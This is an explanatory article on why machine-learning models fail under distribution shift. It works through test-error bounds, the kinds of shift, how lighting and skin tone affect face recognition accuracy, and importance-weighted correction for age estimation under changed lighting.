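# Why machine-learning systems fail when deployment differs from training: lighting, speakers and populations

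## The i.i.d. assumption and the ways deployment breaks it

Machine learning fits a program, called a model, to examples instead of having people write its rules by hand. In supervised learning, each example pairs an input with its correct answer, such as a photograph with the age of the person in it, a recording with its transcript, or a product review with the label "positive" or "negative". Developers fit the model to some of the pairs and hold back the rest as a test set. The model's reported error is the share of test items it gets wrong. Users then apply the model to photographs, recordings and reviews made after the developers collected their data, and its error is often higher. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for any difference between the data a model was fitted to and the data it is used on. They have measured such shifts in face analysis, speech recognition and sentiment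 classification (deciding whether a text is favourable).

A short piece of learning theory establishes what a test score guarantees, and therefore whether the rise in error should be surprising.

### Risk and empirical risk

A distribution, usually written p(x, y), assigns a probability to every possible pair of an input x and an answer y. Lecture notes from Stanford University suggest picturing a very large finite set, such as every possible e-mail of up to 10,000 characters, from which one item at a time is drawn at random. For an age estimator, the set would contain the photographs its camera might take of passers-by, with common views more probable than rare ones. Nobody can write such a distribution down, so developers have only a sample from it.

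Grading a model takes a loss, a number that measures how bad an answer is. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A model's risk is its expected loss over the distribution:

risk(f) = E[loss(f(x), y)], where the pair (x, y) comes from p.

With the 0/1 loss this is just the probability that the model f errs on the next example. Since the expectation runs over pairs that nobody has collected, developers work with the average over the n pairs they do have, the empirical risk:

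empirical risk(f) = (1/n) × (loss on pair 1 + … + loss on pair n).

Michel's doctoral thesis on language models under shift, *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), describes standard training as the search for parameters that make this average small. But a small average over the training pairs proves little by itself. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the open textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the extreme case of a model that only stores every training pair. Its training error is zero, but it must guess at random on anything new.

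Held-back pairs avoid this problem if the i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") assumption holds, meaning that training, test and deployment examples are all independent draws from one fixed distribution. Independence means that one example carries no information about which one comes next. Identical distribution means that the probability of drawing any given example stays the same from training through deployment. Wong (2022), in *Distribution shift*, writes this requirement as p_train = p_test, and distribution shift is any difference between the two. Training data come from the training distribution, and the examples the model meets in use come from the deployment distribution; many papers call these distributions source and target.

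### What a held-out test guarantees

Suppose for the moment that the assumption holds. The measured error on a test set will still differ a little from the risk, because chance may have picked easy items or hard ones. Wassily Hoeffding published a bound on such differences in 1963. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives it for sums of bounded independent quantities, and for the average of n errors that each count as 0 or 1 it becomes

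P(|measured error − true error| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for t gives the 95% margin, t = √(ln 40 / 2n). With n = 10,000 test items, t is √(3.69 / 20,000), or about 0.0136, so the measured error has at least a 95% chance of lying within about 1.4 percentage points of the true error. If a model errs on 5% of such a test set, its true error is between 3.6% and 6.4% at that level of confidence.

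Dive into Deep Learning uses the same relation to calculate how many items bring the margin down to one point. A normal approximation gives 10,000. Hoeffding's inequality gives roughly 15,000 if the bound has to cover only measured errors that are too high, or only those that are too low, and about 18,400 if it has to cover both. In all three calculations, the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many.

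The bound holds whatever the distribution and however the model works, but developers must settle on the model before they look at the test set. If they try twenty models on the same items and keep the best, its score is partly luck. If they use each model's score to design the next, information about the test items leaks into the design, which learning theorists call adaptive overfitting. The bound also requires independent items, a condition that developers often neglect. Ten thousand test words from twenty speakers are far from ten thousand independent draws, because a recogniser that confuses a speaker's vowels in one sentence will keep confusing them in others. The true margin of error is then considerably wider than the one the formula gives.

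The most important restriction, though, is that "true error" means the risk on the distribution that supplied the test items. The derivation involves no other distribution. If a developer responds to doubts about deployment by collecting a million test items from the old source, the margin falls from 1.4 points to 0.14. This makes the error estimate for the old source very precise but adds no information about the new one.

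Any guarantee about a model's error in deployment must rest on some assumption about how the training and deployment distributions are related, because without one the error can be arbitrarily high. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives a deliberately extreme example, in which a classifier sees the same pictures of cats and dogs as before but every label has flipped. A model with 3% error before the flip has 97% error after it, and neither earlier test data nor new unlabeled pictures could reveal the change. Theorists have proved bounds that relate a model's error on one distribution to its error on another when the two are close in a suitable sense.

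Accuracy can drop substantially even when researchers take care to sample new data from the same source. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 images for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs on which researchers had compared image classifiers for almost a decade. They repeated the original procedure, using the same photo-sharing site, uploads from a similar period and the same instructions to the paid workers who checked the labels. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points across a wide range of models, and the best model went from 83% to 72%.

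Recht and colleagues divided the gap between the old and new scores into three terms. Using an interval somewhat tighter than Hoeffding's, they found that sampling error on the new set could account for at most one point. The results also count against adaptive overfitting, which many had suspected because so many groups had tuned their models on the old set. Overfitting would have made the most recent models gain least on the new images, but each extra point of accuracy on the old set went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one, and the ranking of the models barely changed. That left a difference between the two distributions, and the team could recover the original scores almost exactly by admitting only the easiest of their candidate images. The inference is by elimination, because nobody can separate overfitting from shift by looking at a single model. The scores are out of date,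 since they belong to classifiers built up to 2018, but they still show that people who tried hard to reproduce a distribution failed to do so, and that accuracy fell by ten times as much as sampling error could explain.

### Four kinds of shift

A joint distribution can change in endless ways, and most of the useful distinctions come from splitting it into two factors. The rules of probability allow the split in either direction:

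p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y).

Here p(x) is how often each input occurs, and p(y|x) is how probable each answer is given the input. In the other factorization, p(y) is how common each answer is, and p(x|y) is how probable each input is given the answer. Michel defines the standard kinds of shift by letting one factor in a pair change while the other stays fixed.

In covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same ("covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable). For example, an age estimator might be trained on photographs taken in daylight and then used in a dimly lit shop. Dark images are more common there, but the correct age for any given image is the same. Because the training labels remain valid, developers can in principle correct for the shift by importance weighting, which weights each training example by how much more common its input is in deployment than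 in training.

In label shift, p(y) changes and p(x|y) does not. For example, a manufacturer might switch to a cheaper supplier, raising the share of negative reviews from 10% to 50% without changing how positive or negative reviews are worded. This can cause errors even though the model has seen both kinds of review. If a lukewarm sentence such as "It's fine, I suppose" appears in 2% of positive reviews and 4% of negative ones, then 1,000 reviews under the old supplier include 18 positive reviews with the sentence and 4 negative ones, so "positive" is the better guess. Under the new supplier there are 10 positive and 20 negative, and the same guess is wrong two times in three. The change in p(y) leaves p(y|x) unchanged only when the text leaves no doubt about the label. In that case, as Dive into Deep Learning observes, label shift and covariate shift can both hold at once.

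As a rule of thumb, the same textbook suggests assuming covariate shift when the input causes the answer, and label shift when the answer causes the input, as a disease causes its symptoms. Sentiment fits label shift under this rule, because people form an opinion before they put it into words. Faces are harder to classify. Age shapes a face, which suggests label shift, but a change in lighting alters the images within every age group, and label shift assumes that the distribution of images within each group stays the same.

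Concept shift is a change in p(y|x), meaning that the correct answer for the same input changes. "You can hardly hear it" is praise in a dishwasher review but a complaint in a loudspeaker review. Reweighting dishwasher reviews can't teach a model the second meaning, so someone has to label loudspeaker reviews. The strict definition also requires p(x) to stay fixed, but it rarely does in practice. Loudspeaker reviews, for example, use different words as well as giving some of the same words a new meaning.

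Michel cites Widmer and Kubat's suggestion that concept shift comes from an unknown context, and the dishwasher example supports this. If the type of product is recorded along with the text, each pair of sentence and product has one correct verdict again, and the concept shift becomes covariate shift. The kind of shift therefore depends partly on what the developers chose to record as input and what they ask the model to predict. This explains why Dive into Deep Learning and Wong appear to disagree over regional American names for soft drinks. Dive into Deep Learning classes them as concept shift, while Wong classes "soda" and "pop" as covariate shift. They can both be right, because the correct answer changes at the regional border if the model has to name the drink, but "pop" is merely an unfamiliar word if the model classifies texts as favourable or unfavourable.

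Subpopulation shift starts from the observation that most large datasets are mixtures of groups. If group k has its own distribution p_k and makes up a share a_k of the training data, then

training distribution = a_1 p_1 + a_2 p_2 + … + a_K p_K,

and in deployment the same groups appear with different shares b_1, b_2, …, b_K. A speech recogniser might learn from recordings in which 95% of the speakers share one dialect and 5% another, after which a bank installs it in a city where the dialects are equally common. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, separate this from the harder situation in which the deployment groups are missing from the training data altogether, which they call domain generalization. They add that the line is not always clean, since a group may be present in training but very rare.

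These categories overlap, and usage varies. When the groups are the classes themselves, subpopulation shift is the same as label shift. Wong's example of subpopulation shift, a move from equal numbers of dogs and cats to nine dogs for every cat, is therefore label shift by the definitions above. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) instead distinguishes diversity shift, where test inputs come from a region that the training data never covered, from correlation shift, where a coincidental pattern in the training data disappears or reverses. It treats diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift. Real cases usually mix several kinds of shift, and the names are useful mostly for identifying which part of the old data a developer can still rely on.

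### When only the mix of groups changes

Subpopulation shift is the easiest kind to work through by hand, and the arithmetic is worth having in mind because average scores conceal it so well. Take the speech recogniser's two dialects, simplify the task to getting a short command right or wrong, and let the model err on 2% of commands in the common dialect and 20% in the rare one. With shares of 95% and 5%, the average error is

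0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.9% + 1.0% = 2.9%.

In the city with equal shares it is

0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 1% + 10% = 11%.

The error has nearly quadrupled, although the model and its error rate for each dialect are unchanged. Every ten percentage points added to the rare dialect's share raise the average error by another 1.8 points. The test was not faulty either. It correctly put the true error for the original mix between about 1.5% and 4.3%, based on a measured error of 2.9% on 10,000 independent commands from that mix.

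The 20% is the worst-group error, the error on the group where the model does worst. It is the same at both mixes, and the average error cannot exceed it at any mix as long as the error within each group stays the same. For this reason, Koh and colleagues typically score models under subpopulation shift by their worst group. In one of their 2020 examples, a single model classified land use from satellite images with 55.3% accuracy in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa. The test images were also more recent than the training images, so the passage of time may have contributed to both figures. The model's overall accuracy across these two regions could fall anywhere between the two figures, depending on the share of test images from each region.

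Separate group error rates, unlike the average, also make it possible to forecast the error under a new mix of speakers. Anyone who knows the 2% and 20% error rates and each group's new share can compute the 11% overall error before installing the system. However, the rare dialect's error rate is hard to measure precisely. A test set of 10,000 commands contains only 500 in that dialect, and Hoeffding's margin for 500 items is about 6 points, so if the measured rate is 20%, the true rate could be anywhere from 14% to 26%. More data from the old source would narrow that range, but only about 5% of the new commands would be in the rare dialect. It would be far more efficient to seek out speakers of that dialect.

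### How each field counts its errors

Researchers mostly evaluate sentiment classifiers by accuracy, the share of texts classified correctly, which is one minus the error. Accuracy depends on how common each class is. A program that answered "positive" to everything would be 90% accurate on the old supplier's reviews and 50% accurate on the new one's.

A face matcher turns two images into a similarity score, and its operator sets a face-match threshold, the score above which the system declares a match. In one-to-one comparison, such as checking a traveller against a passport photograph, the false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between two different people that the matcher wrongly accepts. *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020), a report from NIST, the American standards institute, writes this rate as FMR(T) because it is defined only for a given threshold T. Biometric Update's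 *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms* defines the false non-match rate as the probability that the system fails to match two images of the same person. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate but causes more missed matches.

A police search differs in that the system compares one image, the probe, with a whole database and returns a list of candidates. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), an evaluation for the British Home Office, distinguishes mated searches, where the database contains an image of the person in the probe, from non-mated searches, where it does not. The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of mated searches whose candidate list includes the right person. It depends on the number of records N, the length of the list R and the threshold T. The false positive identification rate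 (FPIR) is the share of non-mated searches that return someone above the threshold, and it depends on N and T.

The chance of a false candidate grows with the size of the database. Suppose a matcher wrongly accepts one pair of strangers in a million, and it compares a probe of someone who is not in the database with 100,000 records. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false candidate would be 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 9.5%. Real comparisons are not independent, since some people in a database resemble the probe far more than others do, and the National Physical Laboratory warns that the database's demographic make-up can affect how FPIR varies between groups.

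TPIR covers only searches for people in the database, and FPIR only searches for people who are absent, so a pure label shift changes neither rate. It can still change the mix of correct and false matches the officer sees. Suppose TPIR is 90% and FPIR is 4%. If 500 of 1,000 probes show people in the database, 450 searches return the right person and 20 return a stranger for someone who is absent. If only 100 probes do, 90 searches return the right person and 36 return a stranger for someone who is absent.

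Speech recognition uses the word error rate (WER), which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words spoken. If someone dictates "the nurse will call you back before noon on Friday" and the program writes "the nurse will call back before new on a Friday", it has deleted "you", substituted "new" for "noon" and inserted "a". Three errors in ten spoken words give a WER of 30%. WER can exceed 100% because insertions count as errors but do not add to the number of words spoken, so it is not strictly the percentage of words that went wrong. It also gives every word the same weight. The inserted "a" counts as much as the lost "noon", although only the loss of "noon" could make someone miss the nurse's call.

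## Recognising a face under different light

A change in lighting is close to pure covariate shift, because it changes the photographs but not the correct name for each one. Elementary optics also predicts how the photographs change, so we can work out why a program that compares them would confuse one person with another.

### How light alters an image

Computer-vision researchers often treat skin as a Lambertian surface, one so matte that it looks equally bright from every viewing angle. Under a single distant lamp, the brightness of each pixel is then

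brightness = reflectance × strength of the light × cos(angle).

Reflectance is the fraction of incoming light that the skin reflects, and the angle is between the direction to the lamp and the direction that patch of skin faces. The cosine appears because a slanting beam spreads over more skin. Past 90 degrees, the patch faces away from the lamp and stays dark.

Suppose a face consists of only two patches, one facing about 37 degrees to the left of the camera and the other about 37 degrees to the right (cosine 0.8). Person A has a reflectance of 0.6 and person B has a reflectance of 0.5. With a lamp of strength 1 next to the camera, both of A's patches have a brightness of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and both of B's have 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. If the lamp moves 37 degrees to one side, it shines straight at one patch (cosine 1) and strikes the other at 74 degrees (cosine 0.28).

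| | Lamp in front | Lamp 37° to one side |
|---|---|---|
| Person A | (0.48, 0.48) | (0.60, 0.17) |
| Person B | (0.40, 0.40) | (0.50, 0.14) |

A simple matcher might store the two frontal images and give each new image the name of the nearer one. The side-lit image of A lies √(0.12² + 0.31²) = 0.33 from A's frontal image and √(0.20² + 0.23²) = 0.31 from B's, so the matcher picks B. The two people are only 0.11 apart under the frontal lamp, so moving the lamp changed A's image three times as much as replacing A with B would have.

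A dimmer lamp would have done less harm. It multiplies every pixel by the same factor, and a program can undo that by rescaling the image to a standard brightness. Moving the lamp changes the ratio between the patches from 1:1 to about 3.6:1, which no single factor can reverse. (Rescaling would also erase the only difference between A and B, though real faces differ in shape and in the pattern of their reflectance as well.)

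### Variation from light and variation from identity

Adini, Moses and Ullman (1997), in *Face Recognition*, photographed 25 men without glasses, beards or moustaches, using a camera fixed to a robot and aligning every head before the shot. They compared images of each man lit from the left and from the right. On unprocessed pixels, the difference between any man's two images was larger than the difference between him and each of the other 24 men in the same light.

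The team then tried 107 ways of processing the images that researchers had thought insensitive to lighting, such as edge maps and filters that respond to stripes of a given width and direction. Most still missed more than half the faces. The best, which were filters tuned to horizontal features, missed five of the 25, or 20%. Eyebrows, eyes and mouths run horizontally, and their edges come mostly from changes in colour, which lighting affects less than it affects shading. But the lamp had also moved horizontally, which disturbs horizontal edges least, so the filters might have done worse with a lamp that moved up and down. The 20% is probably also optimistic because it is the lowest of many scores on the same 25 faces.

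Some of the processing made changes other than lighting harder to handle. Unprocessed pixels were enough to recognise every man when he smiled, but one of the horizontal filters missed 34%. People who had learned some of the faces identified them in new photographs more than 97% of the time. When the faces were upside down, people's accuracy under new lighting was 89%. Adini and colleagues took this as a sign that people use knowledge specific to faces as well as general-purpose filtering.

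*Eigenfaces vs. Fisherfaces* (Belhumeur, Hespanha and Kriegman, 1997) showed that a program could learn from labelled examples which differences between images to ignore. The established method, Eigenfaces, treats an image as a point with one coordinate per pixel and keeps the few directions along which the training images vary most. If light causes most of the variation, those directions mostly capture lighting. For the four images in the table above, the method finds a direction that separates them by lamp position, with the two front-lit images scoring 0.29 and 0.24 and the two side-lit images both scoring about −0.04.

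Fisherfaces uses the names attached to the training images. It looks for directions along which different people lie far apart relative to the spread among images of the same person, so it maximises the ratio

variation between people / variation within each person.

In the two-patch example, the score is 2.6 times the first pixel plus the second. Person A scores 1.73 under both lamps and person B scores 1.44 under both. But the weights cancel only the change in light that appeared in the training images. With the lamp on the other side, A's image becomes (0.17, 0.60) and scores 1.04, which is closer to B's 1.44 than to A's earlier 1.73.

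With thousands of pixels, a system can cancel out the effects of many more lamp positions. Belhumeur and colleagues point out that, without shadows, all images of one matte face under a distant lamp lie in a three-dimensional subspace of the space of possible images. Three photographs under suitably different lamps are therefore enough to reconstruct the rest. Their "linear subspace" method stores this subspace for each person and matches a new image to the person whose subspace is nearest. Real faces have shadows and highlights, so the rule is only approximate for them.

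To test the methods, they used 330 images of five people from a Harvard laboratory that had moved the lamp in steps of 15 degrees. They trained on images with the lamp within 15 degrees of the camera's axis and then moved it further out. The error rates were:

| Method | Lamp within 15° | Lamp at 30° | Lamp at 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenfaces, ten directions | 0% | 4.4% | 41.5% |
| The same number, after dropping the three strongest | 0% | 4.4% | 27.7% |
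| Linear subspace | 0% | 4.4% | 9.2% |
| Fisherfaces | 0% | 0% | 4.6% |

A developer who tested only with near-frontal light would have found no difference between the methods. When the team added images lit from 75 degrees to the training set, Fisherfaces made no errors at 45 degrees, while Eigenfaces still misidentified 34% of the images. The figures are rough because the 45-degree set held only 65 images of the same five people, so three images make up 4.6% of it.

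A second experiment used 160 images of 16 people, taken at Yale. When the images were closely cropped, Eigenfaces misidentified 24.4% of them and Fisherfaces 7.3%. The images also varied in expression and glasses, so the result does not isolate the effect of lighting. When the crop included the outline of the head, Fisherfaces misidentified one image (0.6%). But each person was photographed all ten times in one session, and Belhumeur and colleagues expected much worse results if hairstyles or backgrounds had varied.

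### Indoors and outdoors in 2002

Five years later, commercial systems coped with ordinary indoor lighting but often failed in daylight. *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002* (Phillips, Grother and colleagues, 2003) describes a US government test of systems from ten organisations on images that none of them had seen. The lighting comparison used a gallery of 787 people photographed under studio lamps. Switching to overhead fluorescent light made little difference to the better systems, but their accuracy fell sharply on photographs taken outdoors the same day. With the false match rate set at 1%, the best systems accepted 95% of genuine pairs indoors and 54% outdoors. The outdoor set held 444 photographs, for which Hoeffding's margin is about 6 points, so sampling error cannot account for the 41-point drop.

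When Phillips and colleagues repeated the test with an outdoor gallery, accuracy stayed about as low as when the systems compared outdoor photographs with indoor ones from a different day. This suggests that the mismatch between an indoor gallery and outdoor probes was not the main problem. Outdoor light changes with the sun and clouds, so two outdoor photographs can differ from each other as much as either differs from a studio portrait. The backgrounds also changed outdoors, so light may not be the only cause. Still, the systems did far better indoors. *Face Recognition Across Pose and Illumination*, by Gross, Baker and colleagues, noted that the best commercial systems of the time were on a par with fingerprint readers for evenly lit, frontal faces.

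### Training a matcher to ignore light

During the 2010s, developers replaced hand-designed filters with deep neural networks, which learn their own features from examples. Such a network converts a photograph into a list of a few hundred numbers, and the matcher compares the lists from two photographs. Training adjusts the network so that photographs of the same person produce similar lists and photographs of different people produce dissimilar ones. If the training set shows each person in sunshine, under office lights and by flash, a person's lists can become similar only if the network discards most of the effect of the lighting.

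This is close to the aim of Fisherfaces, but a network isn't restricted to weighted sums of pixels, so it can also learn to discount shadows and highlights. It must work for people it has never seen, and it can because the same optics determine how light affects every face. The training data must include photographs of the same people under different lighting. A million people photographed once each in a passport booth would provide almost no information about how light changes a face, so a smaller number photographed repeatedly in different places would be much more useful. Developers who know what the lighting will be in deployment can also reweight their training images to match it, as researchers have tried in age estimation.

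Large training sets help mainly because they include more of the conditions met in deployment. A new kind of camera can still give a face matcher images unlike those it was trained on. *LFD* (2026) introduces a set of face images from lensless cameras, which record a scrambled pattern of light that software turns into a picture. On test images of 44 people, a model trained on real lensless images outperformed models trained on ordinary photographs or on simulated lensless images, both indoors and outdoors.

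### What poor light still costs

The drop of 2002 is no longer typical of modern matchers. In the National Physical Laboratory's evaluation, one of them ranked the right person at or near the top almost every time, even for photographs taken in uncontrolled light. Ranking is a lenient test, however, because the right person only has to score higher than everyone else in the database. In its database search tests, NIST (2019) attributed most of the remaining errors to ageing, facial injury and poor image quality. For at least 5% of images, the right person often came first with a score too low to distinguish a true match from a false one. A system that only reports matches above a threshold would miss many of these people.

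The threshold also complicates comparison with 2002, when the examiners allowed one false match in 100 comparisons. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* (last updated in March 2025) describes a test of airport immigration photographs that allowed one in 100,000. A system that accepts 95% of genuine pairs at that stricter setting is far better than one that accepted 95% in 2002.

Daylight and shadow are still harder than studio light in at least some recent tests. In the 2026 lensless-camera study, all the models generally did worse on outdoor images than on indoor ones, and lighting and extreme head angles reduced accuracy more than facial expression did. The study used an unusual sensor and a small number of people, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect is for an ordinary camera.

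At night, the camera may fail to record the face at all. *EventFace* (2026) compares faces photographed under normal indoor light with the same faces under side light and at three levels of dim light. At the dimmest level, the ordinary colour images are almost uniformly black. The two-patch example shows why better training can't help much there. If the frontal lamp has a hundredth of its former strength, A's patches have a brightness of 0.0048 and B's of 0.0040. On a camera with 256 brightness levels, both round to level 1, so the two people produce the same image. Telling them apart requires a longer exposure, another lamp or another sensor. EventFace uses event cameras, whose pixels record changes in brightness instead of its absolute level. In its tests, the scores of same-person pairs stayed well separated from those of pairs of strangers in poor light.

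Images from webcams and surveillance cameras combine poor light with other problems. NIST (2020) found lower accuracy on webcam photographs than on frontal mugshots. NIST's 2017 report *Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) Face Recognition of Non-Cooperative Subjects* used video from places such as a passenger concourse, a luggage rack and a sports arena, where people were "mostly oblivious to the presence of cameras". They looked away, moved and stood at different distances, so we can't tell from a high error rate in such footage how many errors better lighting would prevent. NIST opened a new round of video tests in 2024.

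### Exposure and skin tone

Because reflectance multiplies the strength of the light, the same lamp and camera settings can work for one person and fail for another. Suppose shading makes the light vary by 20% across a cheek. If the camera records the cheek near level 160 of its 256 brightness levels, the variation spans 32 levels. Skin with a quarter of the reflectance is recorded near level 40, and the same variation spans only 8. Brighter light can restore the lost detail, but it may push pale skin to the camera's maximum level, where the shading disappears.

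Public debate about skin tone and face recognition has often started from a different task, guessing a person's gender from a single image. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) cites a well-known study by Buolamwini and Gebru, in which one such program got the gender wrong for 0.8% of lighter-skinned men and 34.7% of darker-skinned women. The program did not match faces, a distinction that news coverage generally ignored.

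In *Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition*, Cook, Howard and colleagues (2019) studied matching directly, using eleven commercial image-capture systems from a 2018 test by the US Department of Homeland Security. Sirotin (2021), one of the team, summarises the design and results. A single matcher processed all the images, so differences between the systems had to come from how they photographed people. Similarity scores for two images of the same person were higher for lighter faces, and lightness predicted the scores better than race did. The strength of this effect depended on the capture system, which suggests that skin reflectance alone does not determine the score and that better photography can reduce the effect.

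Later tests by the same group found that skin tone had an effect in 85 of 158 combinations of camera and matcher (Sirotin, 2022). The other 73 may have no such effect, or the tests may have been too small to detect one. Capture systems also failed more often to obtain a usable image of volunteers with darker skin, and a study that compares only match scores would miss those failures.

A lower score in these results becomes an error only if it falls below the threshold. If one group averages 0.90 and another 0.85, and almost everyone scores above a threshold of 0.60, the gap hardly affects users. At a threshold of 0.80, it might affect many of them.

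Lightness measured from a photograph is also ambiguous. A pixel's brightness is the product of reflectance and light, so a face may appear dark because the person has dark skin or is standing in shadow. *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (Howard, Sirotin and colleagues, 2021) examined whether such measurements can be trusted as a replacement for racial categories.

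In *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (2022), Wu, Albiero and colleagues studied the brightness of the face in the image rather than skin itself. Even with controlled photography, they found a large difference in brightness between African-American and Caucasian faces, and a smaller one between men and women. Faces that were too dark or too bright carried less information, and two images of very different brightness received lower similarity scores. A later version of the paper adds that pairs of strangers had a higher false match rate when both images were underexposed or both overexposed, so bad exposure can cause false matches as well as hide true ones. Wu and colleagues recommend adjusting the light for each person, which is feasible in a passport office but not for a camera above a street.

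In *Lights, Camera, Matching* (Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues, 2025), equalising brightness narrowed the gap between Caucasian and African-American women but did not close it, which suggests that exposure causes only part of the gap. The study compared scores for same-person pairs and measured the gap by d′, the distance between the two groups' average scores relative to the spread of scores within the groups. Equalising the median brightness of the skin reduced d′ by up to 46.8%, and equalising the whole distribution of pixel values reduced it by up to 57.6%. Average scores rose in both groups.

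Even in the best case, more than 40% of the gap remained. Some of that remainder may still come from photography. Two faces with different reflectance can look equally bright only if the light or the exposure differs, and the images may then also differ in noise or shadow. Equalising brightness also leaves other differences in how the camera captured each group. Sirotin gives the example of height. If scores vary with height, the matcher may treat tall people differently, or the camera may have photographed them from a worse angle.

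NIST reports that missed matches depend strongly on image quality, and that underexposing dark skin or overexposing fair skin makes them more common. It also reports that differences in false matches between groups persist even in excellent photographs, so better lighting would not remove them. One possible cause is that a group had too few images in the training data.

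## Estimating age from faces when the lighting changes

Operators of shopping malls and stations want to know the age and gender of the people who pass their cameras, mainly for marketing. Developers usually collect the training photographs indoors under good lighting, but the finished system may have to work in sunlight from one side or in very little light. Ueki, Ihara and Sugiyama (2011), in *Perceived Age Estimation from Face Images*, treated this as covariate shift and tried to correct it by giving some training images more influence than others. Their estimator is dated and the experiment was small, but the team controlled the light in every image, so it is easy to follow what the correction does.

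### An age estimator under side light

Ueki and colleagues recorded about 500 people, half men and half women, under 17 lighting conditions. In the standard condition, the light measured 1,000 lux from above and 500 lux from the front. A dark condition had a quarter of each, and another condition had 190 lux from the left and 750 lux from the right. Each condition had about 2,500 images, five per person. Software shrank every face to 64 × 64 pixels, and a neural network reduced it to 100 numerical features. The estimator computed a new face's age from how similar its features were to those of the training faces.

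To obtain the correct answers, the team asked 72 volunteers to guess each person's age and took the average. The guesses had a standard deviation of about 2 years for children under 15 and more than 6 years for people around 35. Ueki and colleagues therefore counted errors relative to this spread:

loss = ((estimated age − correct age) / spread of human guesses at that age)².

An error of 2 years on a ten-year-old costs 1, and so does an error of 6 years on a 35-year-old.

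The team built separate models for men and women. They trained each model on 200 people and tested it on the other 50, rotating the groups five times so that everyone was tested once. All the test images were taken under the same strong light from the side.

### Reweighting the training images

To make the training loss reflect conditions in deployment, Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, proposed multiplying the loss on each training example by its importance weight,

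w(x) = p_deployment(x) / p_training(x).

To see why this works, write the expected weighted loss as a sum over all possible pairs of an image x and an age y:

E_training[w(x) × loss] = Σ p_training(x) p(y|x) × [p_deployment(x) / p_training(x)] × loss(f(x), y)

= Σ p_deployment(x) p(y|x) × loss(f(x), y).

The training probabilities cancel, which leaves the model's risk in deployment on the second line. This step is valid only because covariate shift leaves p(y|x) unchanged. A developer can therefore estimate the deployment risk without knowing the ages of the people in the deployment images.

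Suppose side-lit images make up 10% of the training set and 80% of the images in deployment. Each side-lit training image gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.1 = 8, and every other image gets 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.22. If a model's average loss is 6 on side-lit faces and 2 on the rest, its unweighted average loss in training is 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.4. The weighted average is 0.1 × 8 × 6 + 0.9 × 0.22 × 2, or about 5.2, which equals the average loss in deployment (0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2).

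### Estimating the weights without labels

In practice nobody knows either distribution. A developer could estimate each one from a sample and divide one by the other, but the number of examples this takes grows exponentially with the number of features, and here there are 100. In *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008) devised the Kullback–Leibler Importance Estimation Procedure (KLIEP), which estimates the ratio directly, using only the training images and some unlabelled images from the place of use.

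KLIEP begins with an adjustable formula for the weight:

ŵ(x) = α₁K(x, c₁) + … + α_b K(x, c_b).

Each c is a randomly chosen deployment image. K(x, c) is 1 when x and c have identical features, and it falls towards 0 as they grow less alike. The coefficients α cannot be negative, so a training image gets a large weight if it resembles deployment images with large coefficients.

Multiplying ŵ(x) by p_training(x) gives an estimate of the deployment distribution. KLIEP looks for the coefficients that bring this estimate closest to the true distribution, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

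divergence = E_deployment[log(p_deployment(x) / p_training(x))] − E_deployment[log ŵ(x)].

The coefficients do not affect the first term, so the program only has to maximize the second. It approximates that term by the average of log ŵ(x) over the deployment images, which involves neither of the unknown densities.

Maximizing the average logarithm alone would push all the weights towards infinity. However, the estimated distribution has to sum to one, so the weights of the training images must average 1. The program alternates between a small step that raises the average logarithm and a correction that restores this constraint and removes negative coefficients. The problem has no false peaks where the search could get stuck.

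With only two kinds of light and one adjustable weight for each, we can solve for the weights by hand. KLIEP maximises 0.8 log w_side + 0.2 log w_other subject to 0.1 w_side + 0.9 w_other = 1. This gives w_side = 8 and w_other = about 0.22, which are the correct ratios of deployment share to training share (0.8/0.1 and 0.2/0.9).

With real images, the result depends heavily on how quickly K falls off. The weights differ sharply between similar images if it falls too fast and are all nearly equal if it falls too slowly. Developers can choose the rate by setting aside some deployment images and checking which rate gives those images the highest average log ŵ(x). None of these steps uses labels. Ueki and colleagues added a step in which they averaged the estimated weights within each lighting condition and gave every image in the condition that average.

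### Why cross-validation needs weights too

The age estimator has its own settings, such as the strength of a penalty on large coefficients that keeps it from fitting the training faces too closely. Developers usually choose these settings by cross-validation, in which they split the training set into parts, hold back one part at a time, fit the estimator to the rest and average the losses on the held-back parts. But the held-back parts also come from the training distribution, so ordinary cross-validation favours settings that suit the training light, even if the developer has weighted the loss during fitting.

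Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, multiplied the loss on each held-back example by w(x) as well. The derivation above still applies because held-back examples are not used to fit the model. When the developer holds back one example at a time, the expected score equals the deployment risk of a model trained on one example fewer. The proof covers any loss and any learning method, but it assumes the true weights are known.

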